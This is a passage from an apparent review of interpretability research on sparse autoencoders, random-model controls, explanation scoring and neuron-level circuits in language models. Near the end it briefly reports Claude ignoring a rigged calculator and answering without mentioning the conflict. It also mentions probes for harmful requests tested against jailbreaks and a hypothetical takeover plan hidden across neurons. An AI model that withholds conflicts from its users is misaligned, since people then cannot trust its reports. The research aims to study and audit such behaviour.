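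Ordinary training improves the scores, but by much less than one would expect if they mainly measured how well latents match features. An interpretability score of 0.90 is poor evidence that a dictionary's latents match features when a heavily restricted version of the dictionary scores 0.87.

### How random the controls were

The nearly frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. If *u* is the random start and *f* is a feature at right angles to it, a latent can move to

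*v* = 0.8*u* + 0.6*f*

This direction has length 1 and a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. In 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with a given feature. Every latent can therefore align with one feature far more closely than a random direction would, while staying within the limit.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of a given feature lying within the permitted range of any latent is less than one in 10³¹⁵. That is a sound argument against a close match, but it doesn't show that the latents stay uninformative. The researchers also tried tighter limits, and the scores can be set beside the movement that each limit allows:

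| Minimum cosine with the start | Highest cosine with a perpendicular feature | Variance explained | Probing with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | 85.2% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 78.5% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 73.4% | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 69.1% | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 43.0% | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The last row uses directions drawn evenly from all possible ones, like the rows above it. The frozen decoder in the earlier table used random directions that followed the spread of Gemma's real activations, which gave it some information about the model from the start.)

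The editing score falls only slightly as the limit tightens to 0.95, then drops sharply when the directions can't move at all. A small amount of learning in the decoder seems to be enough for most of the editing score. The score for probing with one latent hardly changes with the limit, so probing is the less informative of the two tests here.

Each control constrains only part of the autoencoder and trains the rest. When the decoder is frozen, training can still freely adjust the encoder, which determines when each latent activates, and a latent's interpretability score depends on when it activates. A good score for this control therefore shows that latents can be interpretable without learned decoder directions, but not that an autoencoder can be interpretable without learning.

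The frozen encoder removes this kind of learning, and its latents were much less interpretable. Only about 30 per cent of its BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7. Even these have some meaning, because Gemma itself is fully trained. If related texts have similar activations, the texts furthest along a random direction may well have something in common.

Korznikov and colleagues suspect that ordinary autoencoders behave much like the nearly frozen one, using random directions well instead of finding new ones. After a twentieth of its training, one JumpReLU autoencoder explained 80 per cent of the variance, compared with 86 per cent at the end, and most of its decoder directions were still close to their starting values.

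Repeated training shows that many latents move much further from their starting directions than the control permits. The control keeps each latent at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. If two runs started from unrelated directions and a latent in each moved as far as this limit allows towards the same feature, the cosine between the two latents would be only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, well below the usual cut-off of 0.7 for a match. Yet about half the latents that Gerasimov and colleagues trained for GPT-2 had a match in nearly all the other runs. Latents that rarely reappear might have moved much less. Comparing their starting and final directions would test this.

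The controls also provide little evidence about which design recovers more of a real model's features. Frozen versions of TopK did nearly as well as the ordinary version on Gemma, and the researchers infer that TopK's success on artificial data doesn't carry over. But if recovering more features barely changes the scores, TopK could be recovering many more than the other designs without scoring noticeably higher.

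### Checking the scores against known features

Artificial data allow a direct check of whether a score reflects how well a dictionary recovers the true features. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries on the data from *SynthSAEBench*, using five designs and seven values of L0, and compared their scores on common tests with how well they matched the true features. He also built a perfect dictionary by hand, with 4,096 latents that had exactly the right directions and strengths.

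Probing did fairly well, since dictionaries that matched the true directions better usually scored higher, but the scores stopped rising too early. With 16 latents per concept, almost every dictionary identified single features with more than 99 per cent accuracy, although the average cosine with the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing can therefore detect a bad dictionary but can hardly distinguish a mediocre one from a good one.

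Another common test measures how well a researcher can remove a misleading association from a classifier by switching off a few latents. It ranked the perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When the test switched off more latents, better dictionaries tended to score lower. A related test measures whether switching off latents for one concept leaves similar concepts intact. At its standard setting, its scores had almost no correlation with recovery. A researcher using the standard settings could therefore reject a dictionary that contained only true features.

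Artificial activations can't be used to validate interpretability scores, which need text for a language model to describe, or editing tests, which need a real model to edit. These are two of the scores on which the frozen controls came closest to ordinary autoencoders, and researchers can check them only with controls.

### Autoencoders for transformers that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues put the randomness in the language model instead. They trained ordinary TopK autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several altered copies:

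| Version | What is random | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | Every weight, as it was before Pythia's training | The text and a consistent vector for each token |
| Re-randomised | Every weight, with the same average and spread as in the trained model | The same, plus the scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomised except embeddings | Every weight outside the input and output vocabularies | The trained vectors for tokens |
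| Noise control | A fresh random vector for a token each time it occurs | The trained weights in every later layer |

A language model described 100 latents sampled from each autoencoder, and the descriptions were scored on how well they could be used to predict where the latents activate. In the largest model, scores for the random transformers overlapped with those for the trained one, while scores for the noise control were near chance. Explained variance and other measures of reconstruction were also broadly similar for trained and random transformers. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in small models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores differed between a trained one-layer transformer and a random one.

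Autoencoders trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million behaved similarly in the two models where the researchers checked, so unusually short training does not explain these results. The interpretability score also changed little with the autoencoder's settings. For Pythia-1B, dictionaries with two latents per dimension and four active per token reconstructed activations far worse than the standard ones, with 64 per dimension and 32 active, but the latents in both were about equally easy to describe.

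The result matters for counting because the dictionaries were large. The dictionary for Pythia-6.9B had 262,144 latents, 64 for each of the model's 4,096 dimensions. A researcher who multiplied that total by the share of sampled latents with good descriptions could easily conclude that a random transformer, which has learned nothing, has tens of thousands of interpretable features.

A random transformer still processes meaningful text, which probably explains much of this. The same token always enters with the same vector, and the layers don't erase it. A latent can therefore represent the word "small", and a language model can describe it easily. Heap and colleagues show that a random matrix preserves this kind of structure. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, *x* = *Dz*, then multiplying by a matrix *W* gives

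*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*

The output is a sum of the same number of directions with the same strengths *z*, but the directions are different. An autoencoder could correctly recover the input's features from the output without revealing anything the network had learned.

Random networks may also create sparse structure themselves. When the researchers passed featureless Gaussian noise through a small random network, autoencoders could represent the output almost as sparsely as the output from structured data. The researchers leave open which of the two explanations matters more.

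### What still separates trained transformers

One measure did distinguish the models. For each latent, Heap and colleagues computed how widely its activity was spread across tokens, using the same entropy formula as the effective count described earlier. A latent that activates only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that activates equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of ln 8, or about 2.1.

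Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained transformers, as one would expect if later layers represented more abstract things, but stayed low in random ones. One latent for a re-randomised transformer activated on the token "Christian" regardless of its meaning, both in "Christian leaders" and in "Hans Christian Andersen". By contrast, a latent from the trained Pythia-6.9B activated on "Development" and "Authority" in passages about economic development.

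Latents with both high entropy and a good description appeared in the trained model but hardly at all in the others. The average interpretability score didn't show this difference, because a latent for one token and a latent for an abstract idea can score equally well. High entropy alone isn't a sign of learning, because latents in the noise control had it too, with activity spread over many tokens for no describable reason.

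Autoencoders separate trained transformers from random ones more clearly on board games than on language. Heap and colleagues cite work by Karvonen and others that found much more meaningful structure in transformers trained on chess than in random ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its meaningful units, the words, are already sparse in the input. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, may not be sparse in the input, so a network may have to compute them before an autoencoder can find them.

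Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others accepted the results but attributed some of the similarity to how the descriptions were produced and scored, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. This second-hand account is compatible with the main finding, which concerns the scores more than the autoencoders. Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features in trained transformers.

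### What a null model can show

A random control serves as a null model, which shows what results to expect when the thing of interest is absent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes using such models in a formal test. The title alludes to a demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent activity in a dead fish. The proposed test runs as follows:

1. Apply the interpretability method to the real model and compute a score.
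2. Randomise the model *B* times, apply the same method to each version and compute the same score.
3. Count how many random versions score at least as high as the real one.

*p* = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high) ÷ (*B* + 1)

A small *p* means random versions rarely do as well as the real one. With three random versions, *p* can't fall below ¼, however large the gap. Reaching 0.05 requires at least 19 random versions, which takes a lot of compute if each one needs its own autoencoder.

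The choice of null model determines what the test can establish. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several, including randomising all the weights, randomising one block of the network, rotating the activations and using a partly trained model. Heap and colleagues found that, even among fully random transformers, those re-randomised to match the scale of the trained weights gave results closer to the trained model than those with Pythia's initial weights.

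A statistic that distinguishes a dictionary from one null model may not distinguish it from another. For example, measuring agreement between autoencoders trained with different seeds would identify a frozen random decoder, because two sets of random directions would not match. The same test might miss a random transformer, since two autoencoders trained on that transformer could well learn the same single-token latents.

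Subtracting the result for a null model doesn't correct a feature count either. Suppose 80 of 100 sampled latents pass an interpretability test in a trained transformer and 70 of 100 pass in a random one. The number of genuine features among the 80 could still be anything from none to all. A trained model also has to track which word it is reading, so its latents for single tokens may be genuine features even though a random transformer has similar ones. The 80 could also include many abstract latents with no counterpart in the random transformer. The similar pass rates show that passing the test doesn't establish that a latent reflects something training added.

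## Judging whether a feature is interpretable

A pass rate also depends on how hard the test is. Most tests of interpretability start from text that activates a unit (here, a latent or a neuron) and check whether a short description fits that text. The tests differ in who writes the description, which passages it has to fit, and how closely.

### From top examples to a score

The simplest method is to run a large collection of text through the model and read the twenty or so passages on which the unit activates most strongly. If a short description fits them all, the reader calls the unit interpretable. This takes a person minutes per unit, so nobody can do it for every latent in a large dictionary.

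Language models can do the reading instead. Researchers give an explainer model the top passages, with the unit's activation strength marked on each token, and it writes a description such as "text about dogs". They then give the description to a judge model, along with passages the explainer hasn't seen. In simulation scoring, the judge predicts how strongly the unit activates on each token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual strengths. In detection scoring, the judge only has to pick out the passages on which the unit activates.

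Either kind of score depends on which passages are in the test. Suppose a unit activates on 100 of 1,000 passages, and the judge, using only the description "text about dogs", expects it to activate on 50:

| Actual strength | Passages | Judge expects activation | Judge expects none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (10) | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Medium (3) | 30 | 18 | 12 |
| Weak (1) | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| None (0) | 900 | 16 | 884 |

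The description fits all ten of the strongest examples but misses 66 of the 100 passages on which the unit activates. Its score could be almost anything:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| The ten strongest passages and ten random inactive ones | 99% correct |
| All 100 active passages and 100 random inactive ones | 66% correct |
| All 1,000 passages | 92% correct, though expecting no activation anywhere would get 90% |
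| F1 score on all 1,000 | 0.45 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual strengths | 0.93 |

The last row assumes that the judge predicts the right strength for the 34 active passages it identifies and a strength of 1 for its 16 false alarms. The correlation is high because the ten strongest passages account for three-quarters of the total squared strength, so errors on weak activations hardly affect the correlation. With a pass mark of 0.7, this unit would count as interpretable by its correlation but not by its F1 score.

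The opposite error is also possible. Suppose an explanation identifies exactly when a unit activates but gives no clue to how strongly. If the unit activates on a proportion *p* of tokens, and the standard deviation of its strength when active equals the mean, then

share of variance explained = (1 − *p*) ÷ (2 − *p*)

For a unit active on one token in ten, this share of the variance is 47 per cent. It is below 50 per cent for every value of *p*, so a test that required an explanation to account for half the variance would reject one that was right about every activation.

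### What reading examples can hide

Top examples are a small and unusual sample of what a unit responds to. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a layperson's guide to the field, describes latents that seemed precise but turned out to be much vaguer when people looked more closely. One that researchers thought meant "God" might activate on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no logical connection to God. The guide gives no figures for how common this is.

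Reading a random sample of activations as well as the strongest ones reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If one activation in 20 has a second, unrelated meaning, a random sample of 20 will miss it about 36 per cent of the time. With a sample of 100, the chance of missing it falls to 0.6 per cent.

Examples that activate a unit don't show where it fails to activate, however many are collected. The Gemma latent for words starting with S doesn't activate on "short", but it would look perfect to someone who read only its active examples. To find such failures, researchers have to start from the concept and look for text on which the unit should be active but isn't.

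Coherent top examples are also easy to obtain. *stefanhex's shortform* reports a test of k-means clustering, a much older method that sorts activations into groups and replaces each activation with its group's average. This explained 72 to 87 per cent of the variance with the equivalent of one active latent per token, and the groups seemed monosemantic on a quick, informal look at their top examples. The groups may reflect real similarities between activations, but autoencoders with random parts also score well. Examples that seem coherent are therefore weak evidence that a method has found the units the model uses.

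Explanations for the same unit can differ. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents and neurons, lists several for one latent in a dictionary for Alibaba's model Qwen3-32B. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google model, produced "the impact, the most, the risks". OpenAI's GPT-5 mini described the latent as detecting very common function words, especially "the" and forms of "to be". Both could be describing the same behaviour, since each phrase in the first explanation begins with "the". But the first reads like a list of fragments and the second like a grammatical category, so which one a person saw could affect whether they judged the latent to have a clear meaning. The explanations also came from different prompting methods, so the choice of model may not be the only cause of the difference.

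A single explanation is a poor fit for a unit with several meanings. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that methods that write an explanation in one pass tend to describe such neurons poorly, and they propose a system of several cooperating language-model agents. An explainer that has to cover three unrelated groups of passages at once will tend to describe only the largest group or write something vague, and either would lower the score. A low score can therefore mean that the unit has no clear meaning, that it has several, or that the explainer did a poor job.

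Human explanations aren't clearly a better standard. Descriptions that people wrote for some of the 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct averaged 0.55 on an automated score, while descriptions written by a language model averaged 0.61. The model's descriptions may have been slightly better, or the automated scoring may be biased towards the way language models phrase things.

### Why GPT-2 XL went from 1.7 to 70 per cent

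In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models*, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) used GPT-4 to explain and score all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The explanations accounted for more than half the variance in activation for 5,203 neurons, or 1.7 per cent, which is the best-known figure from automated scoring. Far fewer neurons passed a stricter cut-off. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes 1.7 per cent as the result of the project's most generous measure.

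Nick Cammarata, who worked on that project and is now at Goodfire, returned to the same model in 2026. Using modern AI tools, he examined a random sample of 500 neurons and judged that about 70 per cent had just one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Chance in drawing the sample can't explain the difference. The usual 95 per cent margin of error is

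1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.04

or 4 percentage points, which puts the share between 66 and 74 per cent. If only 1.7 per cent of neurons had met the new standard, a sample of 500 would have contained eight or nine of them, not 350. Applied to the whole model, 70 per cent is about 215,000 neurons, 41 times the earlier number. GPT-2 XL itself hasn't changed, so the increase must come from how people examined it. The margin of error covers only which neurons happened to be in the sample. It says nothing about whether another person would have judged the same 500 neurons in the same way.

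Better tools are one likely cause. Cammarata's essay on his results describes a neuron in a more recent language model that activated mostly on "pr", but also on Base64-encoded web addresses and some Bengali. The mixture looked arbitrary until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too. An explainer that can't read Base64 or Bengali would report three unrelated meanings, while a better explainer would report only one.

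Cammarata also asks how he would describe a neuron to someone if he couldn't use groups of nouns, which leads him to look for a property that the examples share, such as a shape or a feeling. He describes one neuron as tracking a sense of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. A reader who listed the products in the top examples would probably miss this and conclude that the neuron was polysemantic.

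The criterion also changed, from whether an explanation could predict a neuron's activations in the 2023 test to whether the neuron has one main meaning in the new one. A neuron can meet either criterion without meeting the other. An explanation that correctly named a neuron's one meaning could fail the 2023 test if it didn't help predict how strongly the neuron activates. The explanation "English dialogue or Korean text" might predict a neuron's activations well enough to pass the 2023 test, even though the neuron has two unrelated meanings.

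Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length in his newsletter thezvi, likewise warns that the 2023 result and the new ones are not directly comparable. Running the 2023 test on Cammarata's explanations for the same 500 neurons could help separate the causes of the increase. It would be due mostly to better tools and explanations if most of those explanations accounted for half the variance, and mostly to the looser criterion if few did. It would also help if several people judged the neurons independently, with some explanations deliberately assigned to the wrong neuron to see how often they passed.

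### The claim that networks are already clean

GPT-2 XL is one part of a much broader argument. Cammarata published his essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, on Goodfire's website on 15 October 2026. It argues that researchers, including Cammarata himself, misread the evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons. His main evidence from recent models is a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, with these estimates:

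| What the neuron pole does | Share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | About 90% |
| Two related jobs | About 7% |
| Not yet understood | About 2–4% |

He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and leaves the details to a technical companion paper. Head Topics adds that the shares depend on where he set the thresholds.

A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron. In models like Qwen3, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two can have different meanings. The share of poles with one main job can therefore differ from the share of neurons. If 10 per cent of poles don't have one main job, between 10 and 20 per cent of neurons have at least one such pole, depending on how often two of them occur in the same neuron. A neuron with one meaning when positive and another when negative would also count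 as two successes, although someone who treated it as a single unit would call it polysemantic. GPT-2's activation function keeps negative values close to zero, so the distinction hardly matters there, which is another reason not to compare the 70 per cent with the 90 per cent.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixture to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts detecting related things as it develops during training. One neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense, though someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it combined two unrelated things. Under superposition, the meanings would actually be unrelated. The essay also lists more ordinary reasons why a neuron might seem mixed, such as poor tools, poor explanations and poor learning by the network.

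One can test this account by saving copies of a model during training and checking whether a neuron's meanings appear one after another, each related to the last. Superposition does not predict such a sequence. The "iy" neuron fits recursive generalization well, but a few well-chosen examples can't show that this account explains most mixed neurons. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o 'pensamento' da IA* (2026) notes that Cammarata presents his account as a working hypothesis and separates his observations from his more speculative expectations.

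The essay's most prominent example is the InceptionV1 neuron that Olah and colleagues, Cammarata among them, had used to illustrate polysemanticity. It responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, which Cammarata now thinks share a V shape. It also responds to fox faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, while round shapes suppress it. He says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred such neurons, each detecting a pose or outline that different objects share.

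The additional examples are good evidence for the new reading, since a detector for cats and cars should not respond to a pool table. But the neuron could prefer V shapes and still respond especially to cats and cars. Head Topics describes a 30 October revision of the essay, which states that the neuron still detects both and that the V shape is the underlying feature they share. Olah and colleagues also listed cat legs among the things that activate the neuron, and a V shape is a less obvious explanation for those. Showing the neuron plain V shapes, and cats with rounder faces, would help determine how much of its response depends on shape alone.

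### How loose the definition is

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

The disagreement is partly about how to group meanings. Cammarata would treat a neuron with two or three meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, arguing that the network treats them as similar. By that rule, the neuron for "iy", "diy" and "do it yourself" has one main function. A researcher who wanted to predict when the neuron activates would need to know all three patterns and might reasonably count three meanings. The two researchers could agree about every activation and still report different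 shares of single-meaning neurons.

A loose definition also makes an interpretation harder to prove wrong. Given enough time, a clever reader can find something in common between almost any two groups of examples, and so can a language model. A shared property is convincing only if it predicts activations the reader hasn't already seen, as the V shape seems to do for pool tables. The 90 per cent figure could serve as a count of understood units only if all the neurons in it passed that kind of test.

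According to Hindustan Times, Nanda also fears that even if researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. In the newspaper's example, a neuron for pointed objects could form part of a plan to take over the world when it activates together with one for socks. The example is fanciful, but it shows a real limit of judging neurons one at a time, because researchers could interpret both neurons correctly and still miss what the combination does. Critics have also pointed out that a full explanation would have to cover how neurons connect into circuits.

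Some replies were much more favourable. Dean Ball, a policy writer who works at OpenAI, suggested that the day of publication might be one of the most important in the history of deep learning. In his longer response, Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he is more cautious and allows that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them. thezvi thinks the essay gives good reason to believe that more neurons have a central meaning than researchers had thought, but not that interpretability will soon be solved.

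That middle position fits the evidence best. The old figure of 1.7 per cent was a poor estimate of how many neurons have a meaning, because a neuron could fail for reasons unrelated to its meaning. The new figures depend heavily on one researcher's judgement, and the essay hasn't been peer reviewed.

### Neurons as the unit to count

If most neurons do have one main job, researchers could count neurons instead of latents and would no longer have to choose a dictionary size. But a model's designers also choose the number of neurons before training. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 MLP neurons because its designers gave each of its 48 layers 6,400. Neurons are parts of the model itself, so two teams studying the same model would at least have the same list to count. But the residual stream, where researchers train most of the largest autoencoders, has no neurons, and a concept such as "social security"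 can depend on several neurons at once.

The case for neurons doesn't rest only on reading examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with latents by asking how many of each it takes to control a behaviour. The behaviour was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as continuing "The parents" with "are" instead of "is". They proceeded as follows:

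1. Take 300 pairs of sentence openings that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural.
2. Estimate how much each unit contributes to the model's preference for the correct verb.
3. Keep the units with the largest contributions and set all the others to their average activation.
4. Measure on 40 new pairs how much of the preference remains.

The main measure is

faithfulness = (preference with only the chosen units − preference with no units) ÷ (preference in the full model − preference with no units)

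where "no units" means that every unit is set to its average. If the preference is 4 in the full model, 0 with no units and 3.6 with only the chosen ones, the faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, does the reverse. It sets only the chosen units to their averages and should come out near zero, because the preference should disappear.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect results on both measures, averaged over four versions of the task. Matching these results with latents from Llama Scope, which has eight latents per activation dimension, took about as many latents. Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units, so the number of different neurons may be smaller.

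Arora and colleagues attribute neurons' much worse showing in earlier comparisons to two choices of method. The first was to use the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together, instead of the neurons' own activations. Switching to the activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. The second was how to estimate each unit's contribution. With integrated gradients, the usual technique, neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than latents. The gap closed when they used RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations during estimation. They took all the final measurements on the original model, so the approximations affected only which units they selected.

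This seriously challenges one common reason for training autoencoders, that neurons are too entangled to give small circuits. Using neurons instead of latents also avoids the error that an autoencoder's reconstruction always leaves. But subject-verb agreement is a simple behaviour, and many others might be harder to trace to a few hundred neurons. Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital. They found small sets of neurons for particular steps, and changing those neurons changed the model's answer.

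A small circuit may not be interpretable. Two hundred neurons could control the choice of verb while each also responded to many unrelated things in other text, and this would not change the circuit's faithfulness score. *do we need sparsity afterall*, an exploratory forum post on Gemma 2 2B, gives some reason to think that a circuit's size and its interpretability are connected. It reports that most neurons in the model exceed an activation threshold on 10 to 25 per cent of tokens, but that the neurons with the most influence on the output behave in a more structured way. Neurons that look polysemantic on a single prompt may become interpretable when compared across varied prompts. The post's author is fairly confident that small sets of influential neurons exist, but less confident that people can make sense of them across tasks and models.

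## Counts compared with usefulness

If latents capture the concepts a language model works with, they should help researchers with tasks such as detecting harmful requests or changing what the model writes about. In 2025 several teams compared latents with simpler methods on tasks like these, and the simpler methods usually did better.

### Detecting a concept

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or a headline made the front page. Their probes used only the 16 or 128 latents whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, whereas an ordinary probe uses every number in the activation. They hoped that a probe limited to a few meaningful latents would be less likely to learn false patterns when examples were few or unreliable.

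The main experiment, on Gemma 2 9B, imitated a researcher choosing a tool:

1. Train five standard kinds of classifier on the activations and pick the one that does best on a set of validation examples.
2. Add the latent probes to the candidates and pick again.
3. Compare the two picks on new test examples.

The score was the AUC, which is the chance that a classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

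With plenty of training examples, a latent probe was picked for only 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding latent probes to the candidates slightly lowered the average score. Adding them also didn't help when there were as few as two examples, or when nearly all the examples had the same answer. In direct comparisons, latent probes did no better than ordinary ones when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test text differed from the training text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in a French translation, because it didn't activate on the French phrase.

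Anthropic researchers had earlier reported a slight advantage for latents on one dataset, using each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, latents won on 19.6 per cent of tasks, up from 2.2 per cent, but the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When those probes could also use the whole text, the latents' share of wins fell to 8.7 per cent. In a companion post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and colleagues write that promising results for autoencoders repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong alternative to compare them with.

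Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a more practical task, detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B. They trained probes on about 4,000 examples, some with jailbreaks (wording meant to get around a model's refusals), and tested them on different datasets with different jailbreaks. An ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999. The best single latents couldn't fit the training examples well. Probes with about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse on the new datasets. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

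Part of the problem was that the autoencoder's reconstructions lost information. When Smith and colleagues trained linear probes on the reconstructions instead of the real activations, the score on the new datasets fell by 0.048 with the original Gemma Scope dictionary and by 0.039 with the dictionary after further training on chats.

The team had built Gemma Scope, but after these and other negative results it lowered the priority of its research on sparse autoencoders. It still considers the autoencoders useful for some purposes. Two of its members, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, also worked on the study of 113 tasks, so the two negative results aren't fully independent.

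### Steering a model towards a concept

Researchers can also use a latent to steer a model, by adding its decoder direction to the activations while the model generates text. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested both detection and steering on two Gemma 2 models. It took 500 concepts from the published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents and used a language model to write 144 training examples for each.

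To score steering, a judge model gave each response 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is

overall = 3 ÷ (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

or zero if any of the three is zero. A response with 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5, while one with 2, 2 and 0 gets nothing. This stops a method from scoring well by making the model repeat the concept endlessly.

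| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in a prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| The latent with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best fits the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

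Difference in means takes the average activation on examples with the concept and subtracts the average on examples without it. This simple calculation beat the latents at both tasks, even though every concept tested came from a latent's description.

Much of the failure at detection came from the automated descriptions used to choose latents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these descriptions tend to focus on individual tokens and miss abstract concepts. When they used the training examples to choose the latent instead, the average score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But counting words scored 0.914, so the latents chosen this way may only be responding to words typical of the examples.

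The steering results also show that a method can be good at detecting a concept but bad at controlling it. Linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst tools for steering, and choosing latents for better detection slightly lowered their steering score.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly dispute the result. They used labelled data to choose and describe the latents and came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark, so the original comparison probably underestimated what the dictionaries contained. But LoRA was itself well behind prompting in that comparison, and a method that needs labelled data loses one of the main attractions of autoencoders, that they can be trained without labels.

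### Whether larger dictionaries helped

Kantamneni and colleagues compared Gemma Scope dictionaries with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents. Size made almost no difference to the probes, and the smallest dictionaries were marginally the best on average. Having more latents active on each token helped more. They also compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

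In *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for autoencoders, larger dictionaries generally reconstructed activations better and had latents that were individually easier to interpret. But larger dictionaries could be worse at isolating a concept, except in nested designs such as Matryoshka. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises the evidence as showing that performance on practical tasks often levels off or falls as dictionaries grow. Splitting and absorption would explain this, since a concept spread over many latents is harder to detect or change using only a few of them.

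These results show that multiplying the number of latents by about 60 can leave researchers no better at a wide range of ordinary tasks. Most of the 113 tasks concern fairly common things, such as sport, sentiment or programming languages, which a small dictionary may already cover. Someone looking for a rare concept may need a much larger one, so the results don't show that extra latents are useless.

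### Whether these were fair tests

Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, objected to how the Google DeepMind team interpreted its results. He argued that probes built from a few latents might not beat ordinary probes even if the dictionary were perfect. He thought the experiment mainly tested whether classifiers work better on new data when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that this is not necessarily true. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a slightly lower score would have been acceptable, but such a large gap suggested that the dictionary had failed to find the right concepts.

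Another participant in the same online discussion pointed out that the model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the one in the labels. An ordinary probe can learn a direction that fits the labels, but a latent that correctly represented the model's concept would be marked wrong wherever that concept differed from the labels.

Marks's objection is a good reason not to treat the probing results as a direct measure of how many features a dictionary has captured. It does less to weaken the practical conclusion that a researcher who already knows which concept to look for, and has labelled examples of it, should usually train a linear probe. Autoencoders are more likely to be worth using when nobody knows what to look for.

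### Finding unexpected problems

Both probing teams found faults in their data by reading the latents that best separated the two classes. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of these latents responded to question marks. Only the harmless requests in their data included questions, so a probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. They fixed this and similar problems before training the final probes, so the linear probes in their comparison also benefited from the autoencoder.

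Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that seemed to activate on ungrammatical sentences, including many that a standard grammar dataset labelled as correct. They had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with 25 per cent of the labels. They used another latent to find that the AI text in a dataset for distinguishing AI-written from human text was more likely to end in a full stop.

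The researchers later confirmed that an ordinary linear probe could have revealed both problems. But by then they knew what to look for, so this isn't a fair test of whether a probe would have helped them discover the problems. A better test would give similar teams the same faulty datasets and different tools, and compare how many faults each team found and how long it took.

Latents can also help to explain a particular mistake. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic investigated cases where the model ignored the output of its tools. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the researchers gave Claude an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and rigged the calculator to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict.

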